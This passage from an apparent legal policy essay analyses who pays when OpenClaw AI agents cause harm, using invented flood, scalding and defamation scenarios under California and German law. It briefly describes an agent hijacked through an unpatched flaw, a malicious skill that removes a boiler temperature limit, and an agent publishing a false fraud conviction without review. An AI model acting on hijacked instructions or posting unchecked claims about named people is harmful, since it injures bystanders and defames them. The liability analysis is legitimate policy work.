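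OpenClaw fits the custom badly because its agents can hurt someone without any attacker or flaw. They send messages, delete files and make bookings as part of their ordinary work. By contrast, React draws web pages and Log4j records events, and neither did much damage until an attacker took control. When the agent at the Australian gym took another customer's place, there was no patch its user had neglected to install. Equifax was easy to blame partly because it had ignored a specific warning for two months. Without a warning like that, it is much harder to say who was careless.

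Attacks on agents can be harder to deal with than the Log4j flaw, which they somewhat resemble. In both, a program reads a stranger's text and treats part of it as a command. Log4j's maintainers eventually fixed the flaw by removing the feature that acted on commands in such text, because a logging program doesn't need it. OpenClaw has to read emails and web pages to do most of what people want from it, so its developers can only limit what the agent may do afterwards.

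The people running the software differ too. LexisNexis and Equifax had legal departments, and Equifax could afford a settlement of more than half a billion dollars. Many OpenClaw operators are individuals, and at least one has hidden their identity from a victim. Hosting companies could block many attacks on React before they reached a customer's server, but no such company protects an agent on a home computer. The supplier of the agent's language model comes closest, but it may notice a problem only after the files are gone.

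OpenAI sells a model that may have produced the harmful action, so it can be both a sponsor and a supplier in the same accident. Apache was never in that position, and neither was Meta when it sponsored React or PyTorch. Meta didn't charge React's users each time the library ran, for example.

The lack of lawsuits against sponsors is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with OpenClaw. People whose data leaked through free software could usually sue a large company, so they had little reason to spend money on an untested claim against programmers. If an agent ruins someone's property, its operator may have no money, while OpenAI has a great deal. The owner's lawyer would then have a strong reason to sue OpenAI as the sponsor, a claim nobody brought against Meta.

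## Three harms traced to those who would pay

This section applies the rules on liability to three accidents. The people, events, sums and percentages are invented, but the law is real. In each case, somebody who never chose to use OpenClaw loses $400,000. Each accident happens once in California and once in Germany, which has already written the EU's Product Liability Directive into national law. The German sums are also in dollars, for comparison.

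### How courts divide the damages

Courts in both places reduce an award if the victim was partly to blame. A victim who is 10% at fault for a $400,000 loss can recover at most $360,000.

Dividing the loss fairly is harder when several people caused the harm and one of them can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, who must then recover the others' shares from them. If one defendant can't pay, the others bear the loss instead of the victim.

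Germany applies this rule to the whole award. Under a bill that the government put to parliament in February, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the defendants in a product case then divide the cost mainly by how far each caused the harm.

California applies joint and several liability only to economic losses, such as repairs, medical bills and lost earnings. For non-economic losses, such as pain and distress, each defendant pays only for its own percentage of fault. Voters made this change in 1986 through Proposition 51. A jury can assign part of the fault to someone who can't be found, but not to someone who owed the victim no duty.

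*Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991) shows what this means when a criminal is involved. A man attacked a customer in a bar's car park. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar for poor security and 5% on the victim. The bar owed 95% of the economic loss but only 20% of the non-economic loss. An operator whose carelessness lets in an attacker is in much the same position as the bar.

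### An unpatched agent floods a neighbour's house

A small property company runs OpenClaw on an office computer and lets the agent control a roof garden's watering system. The project releases a fix for a serious flaw and warns users, but the company doesn't install it for two months. An attacker uses the flaw to take over the agent and opens the valves overnight. Water pours into the house next door and ruins $400,000 worth of walls, furniture and paintings. The neighbour had ignored a leak alarm that evening, and the court finds her 10% at fault. Nobody ever identifies the attacker.

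| Possible defendant | Deciding fact | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Whether anyone can identify them | Liable, but will probably never pay | The same |
| Property company | It left a published fix uninstalled for two months | Very likely liable | Very likely liable |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Whether it owed the neighbour a duty of care and released the code carelessly | Probably not liable, though no court has decided | Probably not liable; the directive leaves out non-commercial free software |
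| OpenAI | Whether its staff caused or prolonged the flaw | Not liable | Not liable |

Both legal systems compensate people for damage to their belongings, and all of the loss is economic, so the company owes $360,000 in either place, however much of the blame belongs to the attacker. If it has only $60,000 and no insurance that covers the flood, the neighbour receives $60,000 and bears the other $340,000 of her loss.

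Suppose the flood also closed the road, and a shop down the street lost $400,000 in sales although no water reached it. The shop would be less likely to recover its loss. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court denied compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. German negligence law usually produces the same result.

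Now suppose that an OpenAI employee who handles OpenClaw's security reports had put this one aside for two months, so no fix existed on the night of the attack. (If the fix had come out late but well before the attack, and the property company had ignored it, the delay would probably have made no difference.) The property company is less to blame in this case, although it still left the agent open to the internet without a sandbox. A Californian jury puts 40% of the fault on the attacker, 30% on the OpenAI employee, 20% on the property company and 10% on the neighbour.

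OpenAI could then owe the full $360,000. If the property company paid its $60,000, OpenAI would pay the other $300,000, even though the jury gave its employee only 30% of the blame. But the neighbour would first have to persuade the court that the employee owed her a duty. OpenAI would argue the employee had merely failed to help a stranger. She would reply that the employee had taken on the job of handling reports, that the project relied on this, and that the carelessness led to physical damage. If she lost that argument, she would again be left with $60,000.

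Her chances against OpenAI might be slightly worse in Germany, where an employer can escape this kind of liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully. She could still argue that OpenAI had organised the work badly.

### A malicious skill scalds a guest

A guesthouse owner installs a skill from ClawHub to manage the heating and hot water. The skill has passed ClawHub's automatic scan. Two weeks later, code hidden in it removes the limit on the water temperature and sends the owner a ransom demand. Before she reads it, a guest turns on the shower and is seriously burned. His medical bills and lost earnings come to $250,000, and the court values his pain and suffering at $150,000. Both legal systems compensate people for injuries.

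| Possible defendant | Deciding fact | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the skill | Whether anyone can identify them | Liable, but will probably never pay | The same |
| Guesthouse owner | Whether a careful owner would let a stranger's add-on control the boiler with no mechanical limit | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| OpenClaw Foundation | In California, whether the claim concerns the skill or the foundation's own promises; in Germany, whether it knew the skill was malicious | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
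| OpenAI | Whether its staff had taken on the scanning and done it badly | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

The foundation's best defence in California is Section 230, a federal law that generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that other people supply. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), thieves took money from customers who had downloaded a fake cryptocurrency wallet that had passed Apple's App Store review. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Section 230 barred the customers' negligence claim. It considered the claims about Apple's own safety statements separately and rejected them for other reasons. So the guest would have a better argument if ClawHub's page had promised that the skill was safe than if it had only listed the skill.

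European law also protects websites that store other people's material without knowing that it is illegal, but they can lose that protection. beck-aktuell's *Mehr als nur Vermittler* (2026) reports that a Hamburg appeal court held the shopping site Wish.com liable for sellers' counterfeit goods. The court rejected Wish.com's argument that it was only an intermediary, because the sellers were too anonymous and the site's presentation was too uniform. Many of ClawHub's authors are anonymous too, and every skill has a card in the same format. But the Hamburg case concerned trademarks and a shopping site, so it only modestly supports a claim over a free skill.

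California's rule makes each defendant liable for non-economic loss only in proportion to their share of the fault. If the court puts 70% of the fault on the skill's author and 30% on the guesthouse owner, and only the owner can pay, the guest recovers 30% of that loss.

| | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and lost earnings | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Pain and suffering | $45,000 (30% of $150,000) | $150,000 |
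| **Total the owner owes** | **$295,000** | **$400,000** |
| The guest receives if the owner has only $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

German courts usually award less for pain than American juries do, so the real difference would be smaller. A court could also find that the owner had been careful enough because the skill had passed a scan, and the guest might then receive nothing. The realistic range is therefore zero to $295,000 in California and zero to $400,000 in Germany.

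He would also have to prove that the skill had raised the temperature, since the owner might have entered the wrong setting or the language model might have misinterpreted a message. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most agent systems don't allow such questions to be answered reliably. In one example, the log shows which agent contacted an outside service but not which agent set the task or how it came to use a particular skill. Anyone reading the log would blame the wrong part of the system. Few systems protect their records against later changes, so a defendant could also edit them unnoticed.

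Suppose instead that a company had sold the owner a "guesthouse assistant" based on OpenClaw and advertised the boiler skill as part of it. In Germany, the guest could then claim the full $400,000 from the company without proving that it was careless. The skill author's crime wouldn't reduce the claim, and it would no longer matter whether the owner had any money. If the company were outside the EU, the guest could also sue the importer that put the product on the European market.

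The same change would help him in California, but less predictably. Whether software counts as a product is unsettled there. If the court treated the assistant as one, the company would owe the $250,000 and at least its own share of the rest, for a total of at least $310,000 if it bore 40% of the fault. California courts have held that businesses in a defective product's supply chain can't use Proposition 51 to split the non-economic loss among themselves. The skill's author was arguably part of that chain, and if so, the company would owe the full $400,000.

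### An agent accuses the wrong engineer

A homeowner asks his agent to research local structural engineers and post what it finds on a neighbourhood website. The agent confuses one engineer with someone of the same name and wrongly writes that she has a conviction for fraud. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the harness has no flaw. Two clients cancel contracts, which costs the engineer $300,000 in profit, and the court values her distress and the damage to her reputation at $100,000. The homeowner doesn't read the post until she complains a month later, and he then deletes it at once.

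Courts seldom compensate people who have lost only money, but defamation is an exception. A false claim that someone has a criminal conviction is easier to sue over than the post that called Scott Shambaugh prejudiced, because anyone can check court records for a conviction.

| Possible defendant | Deciding fact | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | Whether it was careless to let the agent publish claims about named people without reading them | Probably liable, with one untested defence | Probably liable |
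| OpenAI, if its model wrote the post | Whether supplying the words to a user's agent counts as publishing them | Probably not liable; unsettled | Unsettled |
| OpenClaw Foundation | Whether releasing a harness that can post without approval was careless towards her | Very unlikely to be liable | Very unlikely to be liable |
| Neighbourhood website | What it did after the engineer complained | Section 230 almost certainly protects it | Liable only if it kept the post up after a clear complaint |

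In California the homeowner can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but he might invoke Section 230, which protects users of websites as well as the websites. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the state's Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted somebody else's article online wasn't liable for its contents. The homeowner could argue that he too had only passed on somebody else's words, the output of OpenAI's model. The engineer would answer that his agent had written the post on his instructions. Her argument seems stronger, but no court appears to have decided the point. If the homeowner won, his argument would also make OpenAI look like the author.

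OpenAI won the best-known American case of this kind, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The engineer's case differs because the people who read the post saw no warning, and two of them acted on it.

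If only the homeowner is liable in California, he owes the whole $400,000. If he has $40,000 and no insurance for defamation, she gets only $40,000. If the jury also put 25% of the fault on OpenAI, and Proposition 51 applied to defamation (which isn't certain), OpenAI would owe all of her lost profit and $25,000 of the rest. She would then receive $365,000, including the homeowner's $40,000.

In Germany, she could claim her lost profit from the homeowner if he should have known that the statement was false. German courts award money for damage to reputation only in serious cases, and usually much less than $100,000. If a court awarded her $20,000 for that damage, her total would be $320,000. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover losses like hers, so she would have no claim under it even if a company had sold the homeowner the agent, as in the guesthouse example. She might have a claim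 under EU data protection law, which entitles people to compensation for harm from unlawful use of their personal data.

In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. xAI ran both the model and the account that posted the claim, whereas in the engineer's case the homeowner controlled the account and another company supplied the model.

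If the homeowner had read the post on the first day and left it up for a month, he would find it much harder to argue that he had been careful. A German court would almost certainly hold him liable. In California, his main remaining defense would be Section 230, which could still protect him, since it protected the woman in *Barrett* even though she had also been warned. If he had hidden his name, as the owner of the agent that attacked Shambaugh did, the engineer would have to find him quickly, because California normally allows only a year to sue for defamation.

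A strict liability law, which would make a company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care, could spare victims some of this. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for applying strict liability to AI companies. If it covered what a model writes, the engineer could collect from OpenAI no matter how poor the homeowner was. Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

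### Indemnities

The parties could agree in advance who will pay by using an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses. OpenAI already indemnifies some business customers against copyright claims over what its models produce. It could also indemnify the OpenClaw Foundation against claims over code that OpenAI's staff write.

The wording of any promise by OpenAI to cover the foundation's liability would greatly affect how much a victim received. Suppose the flooded neighbour won $360,000 from the foundation over such code, and the foundation had $100,000. If OpenAI had promised only to repay what the foundation had already paid, the neighbour might receive only $100,000 from the bankrupt foundation. She would get the full amount if OpenAI had promised to pay claims on the foundation's behalf.

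An indemnity limited to OpenAI's code would not help the guest, since a stranger wrote the malicious skill. It could also lead to disputes over a faulty function that an OpenAI employee wrote and two volunteers later changed. It also would not bind the victim, who could still sue anyone who is liable.

Under the directive, a company that builds another firm's software into its product can also agree to give up the right to recover its losses from that firm, if the firm was small when it put the software on the market. This could protect a two-person company that sells a bookkeeping skill to a large integrator. The integrator must still pay the customer in full.

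Contracts may not hold up, though. Anthropic's prospectus for investors, published before its stock market launch, raised doubts about contract protections for what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*.

### What insurers will cover

General liability insurance, which most American businesses buy, traditionally covers injury, property damage and defamation, so it would help in all three cases. But standard exclusions available since January 2026 can remove that cover. One version removes all three kinds when generative AI caused the harm. Another removes only the part that includes defamation, so victims like the engineer are the most likely to face a defendant with no insurer. Home insurance often covers defamation only as an extra.

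*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, which an accountant would rely on after an agent's mistake, and that most policyholders haven't checked for them. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the risk specialist Erin Kenneally says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risks, so she gains if people worry about this. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has also warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

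Many other policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that a think tank has told brokers not to assume that such policies cover it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions as well. In the flood, for example, the property company's insurer could say that the damage arose out of AI because an agent opened the valves. The company could say that it arose out of a break-in, and that the attacker would have opened the valves through any program that controlled them.

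Some insurers see an opportunity in this. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such monitoring needn't slow an agent much. When Nian and colleagues had a program check each action in advance and keep a record that reveals tampering, it typically added 8.3 milliseconds. An insurer could require records like these, which would also help an injured guest prove what had happened. But a product for companies won't cover a homeowner who runs one agent on a laptop, and every policy limits what it will pay.

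### A reserve and a published agreement

OpenAI and the other sponsors could also pay into a reserve for security repairs and victims' claims. Its main advantage is that victims could get money without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. But the reserve could run out. A $3 million reserve would cover only seven losses of $400,000 and half of another.

The sponsors would have to decide whether to pay when an operator had ignored an update. Refusing would encourage operators to install updates, but it would leave the flooded neighbour uncompensated because of the property company's neglect. The reserve could instead pay her and then seek the money from the property company. It would recover little from a company with $60,000, so the sponsors would bear part of the cost of careless operators, which they may not want to do.

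Publishing a sponsorship agreement would not compensate anyone, but it would be the cheapest of these measures. The agreement could state who decides on releases, who handles security reports and how quickly, which of Steinberger's work he does for OpenAI, and how much notice OpenAI must give before it withdraws. If an OpenAI employee delayed a fix, the neighbour could use the agreement to show that handling the report was part of that employee's job, instead of spending a year in court trying to obtain internal emails. OpenAI's lawyers might oppose publication for the same reason. But the agreement could also protect OpenAI by showing that a decision that led to harm was the foundation's to make.
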